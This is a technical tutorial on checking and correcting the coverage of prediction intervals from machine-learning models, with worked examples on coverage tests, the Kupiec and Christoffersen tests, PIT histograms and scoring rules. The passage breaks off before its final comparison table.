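# Calibrated prediction intervals for machine-learning models: how to check coverage and how to correct it

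## What a 95% prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range that should contain one future outcome with a stated probability. For example, a model that forecasts a temperature of 18 °C for tomorrow may also give a 95% prediction interval of 14 to 22 °C. The reference range beside a blood test result is usually a 95% prediction interval for a healthy person.

The stated probability of a prediction interval is called its nominal level. Statisticians write it as 1 − α, where α is the share of misses that the interval allows, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If a model issues 1,000 intervals at the 95% level and 950 outcomes fall inside, coverage matches the nominal level. If only 900 fall inside, the model undercovers, and if 990 do, it overcovers. Coverage has to be judged over many cases rather than from a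 single miss, because 95% intervals should miss about one outcome in twenty.

### Outcomes and averages

A prediction interval expresses uncertainty about the next individual value, which varies even when the population mean is known exactly. People often confuse it with a confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about a fixed unknown quantity, such as that mean.

A worked example in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* concerns skin cancer mortality at 40° north, with a mean of 150 deaths per million and a variance of 400, hence a standard deviation of 20. If single values follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, between 110.8 and 189.2. Now suppose that an analyst does not know the mean and estimates it from 100 observations, whose average happens to be 150. At the 95% level, the two intervals are:

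- confidence interval for the mean: 150 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(1/100), or 146.1 to 153.9
- prediction interval for the next value: 150 ± 1.96 × 20 × √(1 + 1/100), or 110.6 to 189.4

The extra 1 under the root accounts for the variation of the new value. With 10,000 observations, the confidence interval shrinks to 150 ± 0.4, while the prediction interval stays at about 150 ± 39. If the range from 146.1 to 153.9 were used to forecast single values, it would contain only about 16% of them.

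A prediction interval can be checked directly by observing whether the new outcome falls inside it, whereas a confidence interval for the mean can't, because nobody observes the true mean. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives this practical advantage as its reason for concentrating on prediction intervals.

### Average and conditional coverage

Let X stand for the inputs of a new case, Y for its outcome and C(X) for the interval that the model issues. Average coverage, which the literature also calls marginal coverage, reaches the nominal level if

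P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Conditional coverage reaches it if

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

The vertical bar means "given that". The average version pools all cases, while the conditional version includes only cases with one exact set of input values.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as by 10–15 mmHg. If average coverage is 95%, the doctor's ranges are right for 95% of all patients, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage is high enough among older patients. Suppose that 4% of patients are under 25, and that the ranges are wrong for all of them but right for 99% of the other patients. Average coverage is then 0.96 × 99%, or 95.0%. Less extreme cases are harder to notice.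 For example, if coverage is 80% for a fifth of patients and 98.75% for the rest, the average is also exactly 95%.

A patient cares about the conditional version, but no method can guarantee it exactly for every data distribution while keeping its intervals finite, except in special cases such as inputs with only a few possible values.

The ≥ sign in these formulas permits overcoverage, so an interval can satisfy them by being too wide. Some works, including *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), use an equality instead, which rules out overcoverage. As Haußmann and colleagues stress, the probability averages over the random draw of the training data and any randomness in the fitting procedure, as well as the new case. A user has only one fitted model, and its long-run coverage can be above or below the average over possible datasets.

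### Exchangeability

Any promise about future outcomes needs an assumption that links old data to new, usually exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines the variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if shuffling them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Informally, the order of the data carries no information.

Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite list, even though each draw changes what remains. Exchangeability therefore doesn't require independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8. The variables are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities unchanged, but they are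 not independent, because if one is 0, the other is 1 with probability 3/4. A series with a trend is not exchangeable, because late values tend to differ from early ones.

If 40 exchangeable values contain no ties, the last is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It has a 1/40 chance of falling below all the others and a 1/40 chance of exceeding them all, so it has a 38/40, or 95%, chance of lying between the smallest and largest of the first 39. The range of 39 past outcomes is therefore a 95% prediction interval for the next one, whatever the shape of their distribution.

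### Training, calibration and test sets

The same reasoning applies to a model's errors, but only if the old errors are comparable with the new one. Errors on the training set usually are not. The fitting procedure has already adjusted the model to those outcomes, so the errors there tend to be smaller than on fresh cases. Analysts therefore divide their data into three parts:

- The training set serves to fit the model.
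- The calibration set, which the fitting procedure never touches, serves to measure the model's errors and correct its intervals.
- The test set serves to count how many outcomes fall inside the finished intervals.

An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how easily an analyst can lose the coverage guarantee by using the calibration data to choose a model. The analyst has two finished models and uses one calibration set to set an interval width for each. Either model's intervals would have guaranteed average coverage on their own. But the analyst then keeps the model with the lower squared error on the same calibration set, and the guarantee no longer holds, even though all the data are exchangeable. This is because the choice favours whichever model happened to have small errors on the calibration cases, and the new case played no part in it. Choosing the model on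 separate data avoids the problem.

Test data similarly lose their value if an analyst checks coverage on them, adjusts the intervals and measures coverage again on the same cases, because the test set has then become a second calibration set. Keeping the training, calibration and test sets separate leaves fewer cases for fitting the model.

### Why coverage is not enough

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) point out in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* that an interval from the lowest possible outcome to the highest covers everything but is useless. This problem is easy to detect because the coverage is 100% instead of 95%. It is harder to detect when the interval is the range of 39 past outcomes, which has exactly 95% coverage but still ignores the inputs. Applied to temperatures on randomly chosen days, this method gives January and July the same interval.

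Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, study this situation in a simple weather model. Each day has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The day's outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. A climatological forecaster, who knows only the long-run record, issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. The variance is 2 because the record mixes the variation of μ with the variation around it. The 95% intervals that follow from these distributions compare like this:

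| Forecaster | 95% interval | Width | Average coverage | Coverage when μ = 0 | Coverage when μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | μ ± 1.96 | 3.92 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Climatological | 0 ± 2.77 | 5.54 | 95% | 99.4% | 78.0% |

The two forecasters have the same average coverage, but the climatological intervals are 41% wider. They also cover too many outcomes on ordinary days and too few on unusual ones. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the difference between two such forecasters purely to the information they base their forecasts on.

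The missing quality is sharpness, which describes how concentrated the forecasts are. For intervals, its simplest measure is average width. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas coverage also depends on the outcomes. Narrower intervals are not better in themselves. If the ideal forecaster halved the width of every interval, coverage would fall to about 67%. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, meaning agreement between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, an earlier conference abstract by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, calls a method sharp if its intervals are on average shorter than those of a naive forecast such as climatology.

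### How models produce intervals

Many models predict only a single number. Producing an interval also requires an estimate of how outcomes spread around that number, and the common methods obtain this estimate in different ways.

**Mean and standard deviation.** The model predicts a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each case, and the 95% interval is μ(x) ± 1.96 σ(x). A common training loss for one case is

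(y − μ(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + ½ log σ(x)².

A larger σ(x) shrinks the error term of the loss but increases the logarithmic term. The loss and the factor 1.96 both depend on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If the errors are skewed or heavy-tailed, the interval's limits can be wrong even when the mean and standard deviation are right. The method also treats the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact.

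**Quantile regression.** The model predicts the interval's limits directly. For a 95% interval these are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the outcome given the inputs. To estimate the quantile at level τ, the fitting procedure minimises the pinball loss. For an outcome y and a predicted quantile q it is

- τ (y − q) if y ≥ q
- (1 − τ) (q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.975, an outcome one unit above the prediction adds 0.975 to the loss, and an outcome one unit below adds 0.025. Minimizing the expected loss therefore pushes the prediction upwards until few outcomes exceed it. Let F(q) be the probability of an outcome below the prediction q. Raising q slightly increases the expected loss by (1 − τ) F(q) per unit and reduces it by τ (1 − F(q)) per unit. These effects balance when F(q) = τ, so the best prediction is the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best prediction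 is the median.

Quantile regression doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, but it has to estimate the tails from few cases. Among 1,000 training outcomes, only about 25 lie beyond each true limit of a 95% interval. Dewolf and colleagues identify this scarcity as a weakness. A model trained for the 95% limits also needs additional outputs to give an 80% interval.

**Bayesian models.** Here the analyst chooses a prior distribution over the model's parameters θ and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for each θ. Bayes' rule combines them with the data D into a posterior distribution p(θ | D). The predictive distribution averages over all parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability:

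p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

The interval comes from the quantiles of this distribution. It includes the randomness of outcomes and the uncertainty about θ, but it depends on the prior and the likelihood. For a Gaussian process, a model that treats all outcomes as jointly normal, the calculation can be exact. The analyst must still choose a function for how strongly outcomes at different inputs are related, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of cases. For neural networks, the integral can't be computed exactly, so analysts replace the posterior with a simpler distribution or use considerable computing time to draw samples from it. Haußmann and colleagues warn that intervals from such approximations may be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

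**Ensembles.** The analyst trains several models, for instance neural networks with different random starting values, and uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. That spread shows only how much the models' estimates of the mean differ. Suppose the models in the skin cancer example predict 150 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between them. An interval based on that spread runs from 146.1 to 153.9, the same as the confidence interval above, and would again contain about 16% of single values. Dewolf and colleagues describe a remedy in which each model also predicts a variance, and the average of these variances is added to the variance between models. Here the total variance is 400 + 4 = 404, which gives an interval from 110.6 to 189.4. The result still relies on an assumed normal distribution, and on a handful of trained models to represent everything the data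 leave undetermined.

The newest approach uses a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many datasets. It takes a new table's training cases as context and predicts further cases without retraining. Many of these models output a whole predictive distribution for each case. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such models, represents each distribution by 199 quantiles, from the 0.5% level to the 99.5% level in steps of half a percentage point. A 95% interval then runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile, and intervals at other levels need no further training. The user doesn't choose a prior or an error distribution, but must still assume that patterns from pretraining suit the new table, and can check this only on outcomes from that table.

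All these methods estimate the limits, so their coverage can miss the nominal level. A common claim is that the stated coverage is as hard to achieve as accuracy. Testing this requires measuring the two separately, as Zhao and colleagues do with distinct scores for point predictions, coverage and interval width. It also requires comparing how much data and effort it takes to bring average coverage to 95% with how much accurate predictions take. The comparison may change when the 95% must hold for each kind of case, at a useful width, or after conditions have shifted.

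## Measuring coverage on held-out data

To measure coverage, an analyst issues intervals for cases that the model has never seen and counts how many of the outcomes fall inside. The order of the steps matters:

1. Set aside a test set that plays no part in fitting the model, tuning its settings or recalibrating its intervals.
2. Freeze the intervals by saving both limits for every test case before looking at any test outcome.
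3. Count the outcomes inside their intervals. An outcome exactly on a limit counts as inside.
4. Count the misses below the lower limit and the misses above the upper limit separately.
5. Report the mean width of the intervals next to the coverage.

For n test cases with outcomes yᵢ and limits lᵢ and uᵢ, the two main results are

coverage = (number of cases with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / n

mean width = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ).

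Mean width is in the units of the outcome. Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, also give a version divided by the range of the outcomes, which makes datasets with different units easier to compare. Intervals that miss their nominal level can be narrower with lower coverage or wider with higher coverage. Reporting coverage and width separately lets the reader see this, while a single score can hide it. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (2018) proposes two conditions that any score combining them should meet and shows that several popular approaches fail them.

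### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower blood pressure, and an analyst tests its 95% intervals on 1,000 new patients with one reading each. The intervals have a mean width of 18 mmHg and contain 912 of the 1,000 outcomes, so measured coverage is 91.2%.

Chance alone could explain some shortfall. If the test patients are independent draws from one population, each has the same probability c of falling inside, where c is the model's true coverage. This holds even if the model covers some kinds of patient better than others, because each draw is equally likely to produce any kind. The number inside then follows a binomial distribution, and measured coverage has a standard error, or typical chance deviation from c, of

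√(c(1 − c)/n).

With c = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.69 percentage points. The shortfall of 3.8 points is about 5.5 standard errors, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

The analyst can also ask which values of true coverage are compatible with the count. The Wilson interval contains every c that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured coverage p̂. Solving for c gives the limits

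(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson confidence interval for true coverage here runs from 89.3% to 92.8%. The simpler formula p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable when misses are rare. If all 100 of 100 outcomes fall inside their prediction intervals, the simpler formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

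Counting misses above and below the intervals separately can show which limit is off. A 95% interval between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles should miss about 25 of 1,000 outcomes on each side, with a standard error of 4.9. If 21 of the 88 misses lie below the intervals and 67 above, the lower limits look sound and the upper limits are too low. Widening both sides equally would make the intervals extend lower than necessary.

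These calculations describe one frozen model. To judge the whole fitting procedure, an analyst has to refit the model on several splits and compare the results. Haußmann and colleagues note that a model can have correct coverage even if its assumptions rule out the true distribution, so passing a coverage test does not show that the model is correct.

### How many cases a test needs

With 100 patients instead of 1,000, the standard error is 2.2 points. If 91 outcomes fall inside their intervals, the shortfall is only 1.8 standard errors, and the Wilson interval for coverage runs from 83.8% to 95.2%. The result is therefore compatible both with correct coverage and with prediction intervals that miss three times as often as they should.

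To measure coverage near 95% to within ±1 point, with 95% confidence, an analyst needs

n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 independent cases.

Halving the margin takes four times as many.

| Independent test cases | Standard error at 95% coverage | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | ±4.3 points |
| 500 | 0.97 points | ±1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | ±1.4 points |
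| 1,825 | 0.51 points | ±1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 0.22 points | ±0.4 points |

These numbers apply to coverage over all cases. A subgroup needs as many cases of its own for the same precision.

### The Kupiec test

The best-known formal test of the miss rate comes from banking. Banks report a value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. It is a prediction interval with one limit, and days with larger losses are its misses. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed comparing the likelihood of the observed misses under the promised miss rate α with their likelihood under the observed rate. If x of n outcomes are misses and a = x/n, the statistic is

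LR = 2 [x ln(a/α) + (n − x) ln((1 − a)/(1 − α))].

The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the stated rate and grows as the observed rate moves above or below it. For an accurate model with many independent cases, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The 88 misses in 1,000 give 25.0, which an accurate model would reach less than once in a million tests. Nine misses in 100 give 2.75, which is below 3.84, so the test does not reject the model.

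That second result is weak evidence in the model's favour. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, reports Kupiec's figures for a bank whose losses exceed the reported limit on 3% of days instead of 1%. One year of daily data has only a 65% chance of exposing the error, and two years have roughly a 90% chance. The error is hard to detect because even an accurate 99% limit produces only two or three misses a year. Misses are more common at the 95% level, but small errors still take many cases to find. An analyst needs about 1,030 independent cases for an 80% chance of rejecting a model whose 95% intervals actually cover 93%.

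### When test cases are not independent

All these numbers assume that each case adds fresh information. Suppose the 1,000 blood pressure readings come from 50 patients with 20 readings each. If the model misjudges a patient, it will probably miss several of that patient's readings. Measured coverage is still right on average, but its standard error is larger than the binomial formula suggests. With m readings per patient and a correlation ρ between misses in the same patient, the variance grows by a factor of

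1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The 1,000 readings then give as much information as about 208 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.69 to 1.5 points, so the shortfall of 3.8 points is 2.5 standard errors instead of 5.5.

An analyst rarely knows ρ but can avoid needing it by resampling whole patients. The analyst draws 50 patients at random with replacement, keeps all the readings from each patient drawn, and calculates coverage. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval for coverage. Resampling single readings would break up the clusters and reproduce the binomial error. With only a handful of patients, even resampling whole patients tends to give intervals that are too narrow, and the only real remedy is to collect data from more patients.

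Overlapping forecast windows cause the same problem. If a model forecasts total rainfall over the next 30 days and issues a new forecast every day, neighbouring outcomes share 29 days of rain. One storm can put dozens of consecutive outcomes above their intervals. Among 1,000 daily forecasts, only 34 windows do not overlap. The analyst can score every thirtieth forecast, which is simple but discards some information. Alternatively, the analyst can resample blocks of consecutive forecasts, with each block spanning much more than 30 days.

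### Leakage between training and test data

A coverage estimate looks more precise than it is when test examples depend on one another. Dependence between the training and test sets can also make coverage look better than it is, and resampling the test set can't correct this.

If readings from one patient are in both the training and test sets, the model can learn that patient's usual response during training, so its errors on the test readings will be smaller than on a new patient's. Putting all of a patient's readings in the same set prevents this. But if the model will only be used on patients in its training data, it is better to train on each patient's earlier readings and test on later ones.

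Forecasts need a split by time, with the test period after the training period. If windows overlap, there must also be a gap between the two periods. In the rainfall example, the last training window must end before the first test window begins, or the model trains on rain that also counts towards test outcomes.

Duplicates are easy to overlook, particularly in tables merged from several sources. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test cases are copies of training cases, and a flexible model covers all of them because it has memorised them. If it covers 93% of the other 800, measured coverage is 94.4%, within one standard error of the 95% target. The analyst should search for exact and near copies before splitting the data, then either delete the extras or keep each set of copies together in the training, calibration or test set.

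### The Christoffersen test for clustered misses

Even with a clean split, misses can cluster in time because the model adapts too slowly to changing conditions. Its intervals are then too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones, though average coverage may still match the target exactly. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised earlier work for testing only average coverage even where the size of errors clearly changed over time.

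Christoffersen's test asks whether a miss is more likely just after another miss. Campbell gives an example in which the miss rate is 20% after a miss and 4.2% after a hit, which averages out at 5%. In 1,000 consecutive forecasts with these rates, the 999 pairs of neighbours could look like this:

| Previous outcome | Next inside | Next a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 909 | 40 | 4.2% |
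| Miss | 40 | 10 | 20% |

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of times that state i precedes state j, where 1 is a miss and 0 is a hit. Let a₀ and a₁ be the miss rates after a hit and after a miss, and a the miss rate over all pairs. The test compares the likelihood with two separate rates to the likelihood with one:

L₂ = (1 − a₀)^n₀₀ · a₀^n₀₁ · (1 − a₁)^n₁₀ · a₁^n₁₁

L₁ = (1 − a)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) · a^(n₀₁ + n₁₁)

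LR = 2 ln(L₂/L₁).

Here the statistic is 15.3, far above the threshold of 3.84. The Kupiec statistic for the same series is zero, because 50 of 1,000 outcomes are misses. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of the miss rate and independence, with a threshold of 5.99.

The joint test is not always the better choice. With one year of daily data and the miss rates above, Campbell found that the joint test detected the fault 50% of the time, against 56% for the independence test alone. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250-day samples of returns whose variance changed from day to day and tested several 99% limits on them. One method took its limit from the previous 500 returns and so adapted too slowly. The Kupiec test rejected it in only 23% of samples and the joint test in only 33%, with both set to reject an accurate model 5% of the time.

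The test is weak partly because it looks back only one step. If misses tend to recur after a week, the table of neighbours may not reveal the pattern. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, instead examine the waiting times between misses. With accurate 95% intervals, the average wait is 20 forecasts, and the chance of a miss does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. Clustering produces too many short waits and too many long ones. They fit a distribution with an extra parameter b, which equals 1 if the chance of a miss does not depend on the time since the last one and falls below 1 if misses cluster, and test whether b = 1. In one comparison that Campbell cites, this approach detected a faulty model 46% of the time, against 28% for the test based on neighbours.

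The thresholds 3.84 and 5.99 are approximate and can be misleading when there are few misses, so Christoffersen and Pelletier rely on simulation. For the joint test, a computer can generate thousands of series of the same length, with independent misses at the promised rate, and count how often the test statistic is at least as large as the one observed.

The test also needs data in a meaningful order and forecasts whose periods do not overlap. Even ideal intervals for 30-day rainfall would produce runs of misses if issued daily, because consecutive forecasts share 29 days. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that the original test is also unsuitable when volatility follows a periodic pattern, and consider a regression-based test instead.

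### Choosing among many models

Even a clean test set can make a model look better calibrated than it is if the analyst also uses it to choose the model. Suppose that 20 models all have a true coverage of 93%, and that the analyst tests each on 1,000 cases and keeps the one closest to the 95% target. Each measured coverage has a standard error of 0.81 points. If the models' chance errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured coverages will average about 94.5%. The chosen model will look almost perfectly calibrated, although its true coverage is still 93%. The effect is smaller, but still present, when the models are tested on the same cases, because they tend to miss the same outcomes.

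The analyst should choose the model on other data and use the test set only to evaluate the chosen model. If all 20 results are already known, a partial remedy is to give each model a 99.75% confidence interval instead of a 95% one, which keeps the chance that any of the 20 intervals is wrong below 5%. For a measured coverage of 94.5%, the 99.75% interval runs from about 92.3% to 96.7%, which includes the true coverage of 93%. New test cases would give a more precise estimate.

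### Fixing a pass criterion in advance

Analysts often pass a model if its coverage does not differ significantly from 95%. Under this rule, a model is more likely to pass on a small test set, and almost any model passes with 50 cases. With a million cases, a model would fail for a deviation too small to matter.

A better rule starts from the lowest coverage that users could tolerate. Suppose this is 93%, and a model passes only if the lower Wilson limit is above it. With 1,000 independent cases, at least 946 outcomes must fall inside their intervals. A model with a true coverage of 93% would pass about 2% of the time, but one with exactly 95% would pass only about 75% of the time. With 2,000 cases, at least 1,883 outcomes must fall inside, and the model with 95% coverage would pass about 96% of the time. The analyst can do this calculation before collecting any outcomes and choose a test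 set large enough that a good model is likely to pass. A model recalibrated on a small calibration set needs some extra allowance, because its true coverage varies with the cases in that set.

Bank supervisors faced the same trade-off with far fewer misses to count. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) judges 99% limits over 250 trading days. Its authors found no single cut-off that would spare accurate models and also catch the inaccurate ones that mattered. If seven or more misses meant rejection, for example, a model with a true coverage of 97% would still escape 37.5% of the time. They therefore defined three zones:

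- Green, up to four misses: the result alone gives no reason for concern.
- Yellow, five to nine: the evidence is inconclusive, the bank should supply more information, and its capital requirement may rise.
- Red, ten or more: the model almost certainly has a problem.

An accurate model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time, and a model with 97% coverage falls inside it about 13% of the time. A middle zone lets the supervisor ask for more evidence instead of having to judge the model on a few misses.

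The criterion should also set a maximum mean width or require the model to beat an existing one on the same cases. The analyst should name any other measures in advance. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 26 datasets and found that they often disagreed about whether the same recalibration had helped, so an analyst who chooses afterwards could pick the one that makes the result look best. The plan should also reserve untouched cases for a second test, in case the model fails and the analyst corrects its intervals.

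## Diagnosing the form of a miscalibration

Coverage at one nominal level shows how often a model's intervals miss, but not why. The intervals may have the wrong width or sit too far to one side, or they may work for ordinary cases but fail on extreme ones. These faults need different corrections. If a model gives a whole predictive distribution for each case, or many of its quantiles, comparing these with the test outcomes usually shows which fault it has.

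### PIT values and their histogram

The probability integral transform (PIT) value of an outcome is the probability that the model assigned to outcomes no larger than the one observed. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature as a normal distribution with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. If the temperature is 20 °C, it lies one standard deviation above the mean, so its PIT value is 0.84.

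If the predictive distributions are right, 10% of outcomes fall below the predicted 10% quantile, another 10% fall between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of the PIT values is roughly flat. The 95% interval between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles contains the outcomes with PIT values from 0.025 to 0.975, so the histogram shows the coverage of every central interval at once.

The table gives the expected number of outcomes in four of the ten bins, for 1,000 cases and a normal model with different faults.

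| Model | 0–0.1 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.9–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Flat |
| Standard deviation 0.8 of the true one | 153 | 80 | 80 | 153 | U-shaped |
| Standard deviation 1.25 times the true one | 55 | 124 | 124 | 55 | Humped |
| Mean too low by half a standard deviation | 37 | 83 | 94 | 217 | Slopes upwards |

A U-shaped histogram means that too many outcomes land in the outer parts of the predicted distributions, so the intervals are too narrow. A hump means that the intervals are too wide. The bars rise to the right if the predictions are too low and fall if they are too high.

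Chance also makes the bars uneven. With 1,000 independent cases, a bar with an expected height of 100 has a standard error of 9.5, so chance can easily explain a height of 115 but not 153. To test all the bars together, the analyst can compute Pearson's chi-squared statistic by squaring the difference between each bar's observed and expected counts, dividing by the expected count, and adding up the results. With ten bins, the statistic exceeds 16.9 about 5% of the time when the model is correct. For the model with the small standard deviation, it is about 74.

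A U shape can also appear when the model's mean is too low for some cases and too high for others. If it is half a standard deviation too low for half of the cases and equally too high for the rest, the histograms of the two groups slope in opposite directions and add up to a U, with about 127 outcomes in each outer bin. Wider intervals would restore average coverage, but correcting the means would do so without the extra width. Plotting a separate histogram for each group would show the slopes.

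A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. The climatological forecaster in the weather example issues the same distribution every day and still gets a flat histogram in the long run. Counts and other discrete outcomes need an adjustment, because even a perfect model gives them uneven PIT values. The usual one is to draw each PIT value at random between the predicted probability of an outcome below the observed one and the predicted probability of an outcome at or below it.

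For models that predict a mean and a standard deviation, Haußmann and colleagues describe a quicker check. The analyst subtracts the predicted mean from each outcome and divides by the predicted standard deviation. If the errors are normal and the model is right, these normalised residuals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.8 times the true one, the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.25. If the predicted mean is half a standard deviation too low, they average 0.5.

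### Observed against nominal coverage

A coverage plot shows observed coverage against nominal level, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The normal model whose standard deviation is 0.8 of the true one falls below the diagonal throughout. Its 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% intervals cover about 41%, 69%, 88% and 96% of outcomes. The 95% interval, for example, extends 1.96 stated standard deviations from the mean, which is only 0.8 × 1.96 = 1.57 true ones, and 88.3% of a normal distribution lies within that distance.

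The coverage gap in percentage points is largest near the middle levels, but the relative increase in misses is greatest at the highest levels. The 50% intervals miss 59% of outcomes instead of 50%, while the 99% intervals miss almost four times the expected 1%.

| Fault | 50% level | 80% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.8 of the true one | 41.1% | 69.5% | 88.3% | 96.1% |
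| Standard deviation 1.25 times the true one | 60.1% | 89.1% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Mean too low by half a standard deviation | 44.9% | 74.5% | 92.1% | 98.0% |
| 2% of errors come from a distribution five times as wide | 49.2% | 78.8% | 93.7% | 97.8% |
| Correct mean and standard deviation, but heavy-tailed outcomes | 67.3% | 88.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

The fourth fault might come from a sensor that occasionally malfunctions. It is hard to detect except in the tails. In 1,000 cases, the 80% intervals would miss about 212 outcomes instead of 200, which is within one standard error. The 99% intervals would miss about 22 instead of 10, an excess of almost four standard errors.

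In the last row, the model assumes a normal distribution, but the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a narrow peak and heavy tails. An analyst who tested only the 95% level would find coverage of 95.7% and probably pass the model, though its 99% intervals miss twice as often as they should. A ten-bin PIT histogram would have a hump, which would wrongly suggest that the intervals are too wide at every level. The heavy tails appear only in finer bins. With bins half a per cent wide, the first and last each hold about 10 of 1,000 outcomes instead of 5.

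A shifted mean and a small standard deviation look alike in this plot because both lower the coverage of central intervals. A one-sided version, which shows the share of outcomes at or below each predicted quantile, distinguishes them. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) plots this curve and also uses it to correct the whole predictive distribution. With the small standard deviation, 15% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 85% below the 90% quantile, so the curve crosses the diagonal in the middle. With the low mean, the shares are 4% and 78%, and the curve stays below the diagonal.

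Kuleshov and colleagues summarise the plot by summing the squared gaps between the curve and the diagonal at chosen levels. The sum depends on how many levels the analyst chooses and doesn't show the direction of the miscalibration, but it measures something separate from accuracy. On a kinematics dataset, the most accurate of their four uncorrected models had a mean absolute percentage error of 0.097 and the worst calibration error, 0.228. Bayesian linear regression was the least accurate, at 0.267, and the best calibrated, at 0.024. The order differed on other datasets.

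### The interval score

A model that gives only one interval per case has no PIT values, but an analyst can still score its intervals. For an interval from l to u at the level 1 − α and an outcome y, the interval score is

- u − l if y is inside
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u.

Lower scores are better. At the 95% level, 2/α is 40. If the interval runs from 10 to 30 and the outcome is 33, the score is 20 + 40 × 3 = 140. An outcome of 29 would score 20, the width of the interval, and an outcome of 30.1 would score 24, because the penalty depends on the distance of the miss.

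The interval score is proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true one. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) points out that the score is proportional to the sum of the pinball losses for the two limits. At the 95% level, it is 40 times that sum. The true quantiles minimise the expected pinball loss, so the best limits are the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

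The interval score favours intervals that miss equally often on each side. For skewed outcomes, a shorter interval with unequal misses can have the same coverage but a worse expected score.

Some methods occasionally produce infinite intervals, which make the average score infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) averages the score over finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Readers need both figures because a method could improve its average by producing infinite intervals for hard cases.

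### The CRPS and what a single score can hide

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole predictive distribution. Let F(z) be the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than z. The score for an outcome y is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. It measures the squared gap between the predicted curve and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed outcome. The CRPS is proper, lower values are better, and it has the same unit as the outcome. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, it equals the absolute error.

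Both scores combine calibration and sharpness, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. The table compares the long-run average scores of four models with normal predictive distributions. The first three have errors with a standard deviation of 1, but their predictive standard deviations differ. The fourth uses less information about each case, so its errors have a standard deviation of 1.1, which matches its predictive standard deviation.

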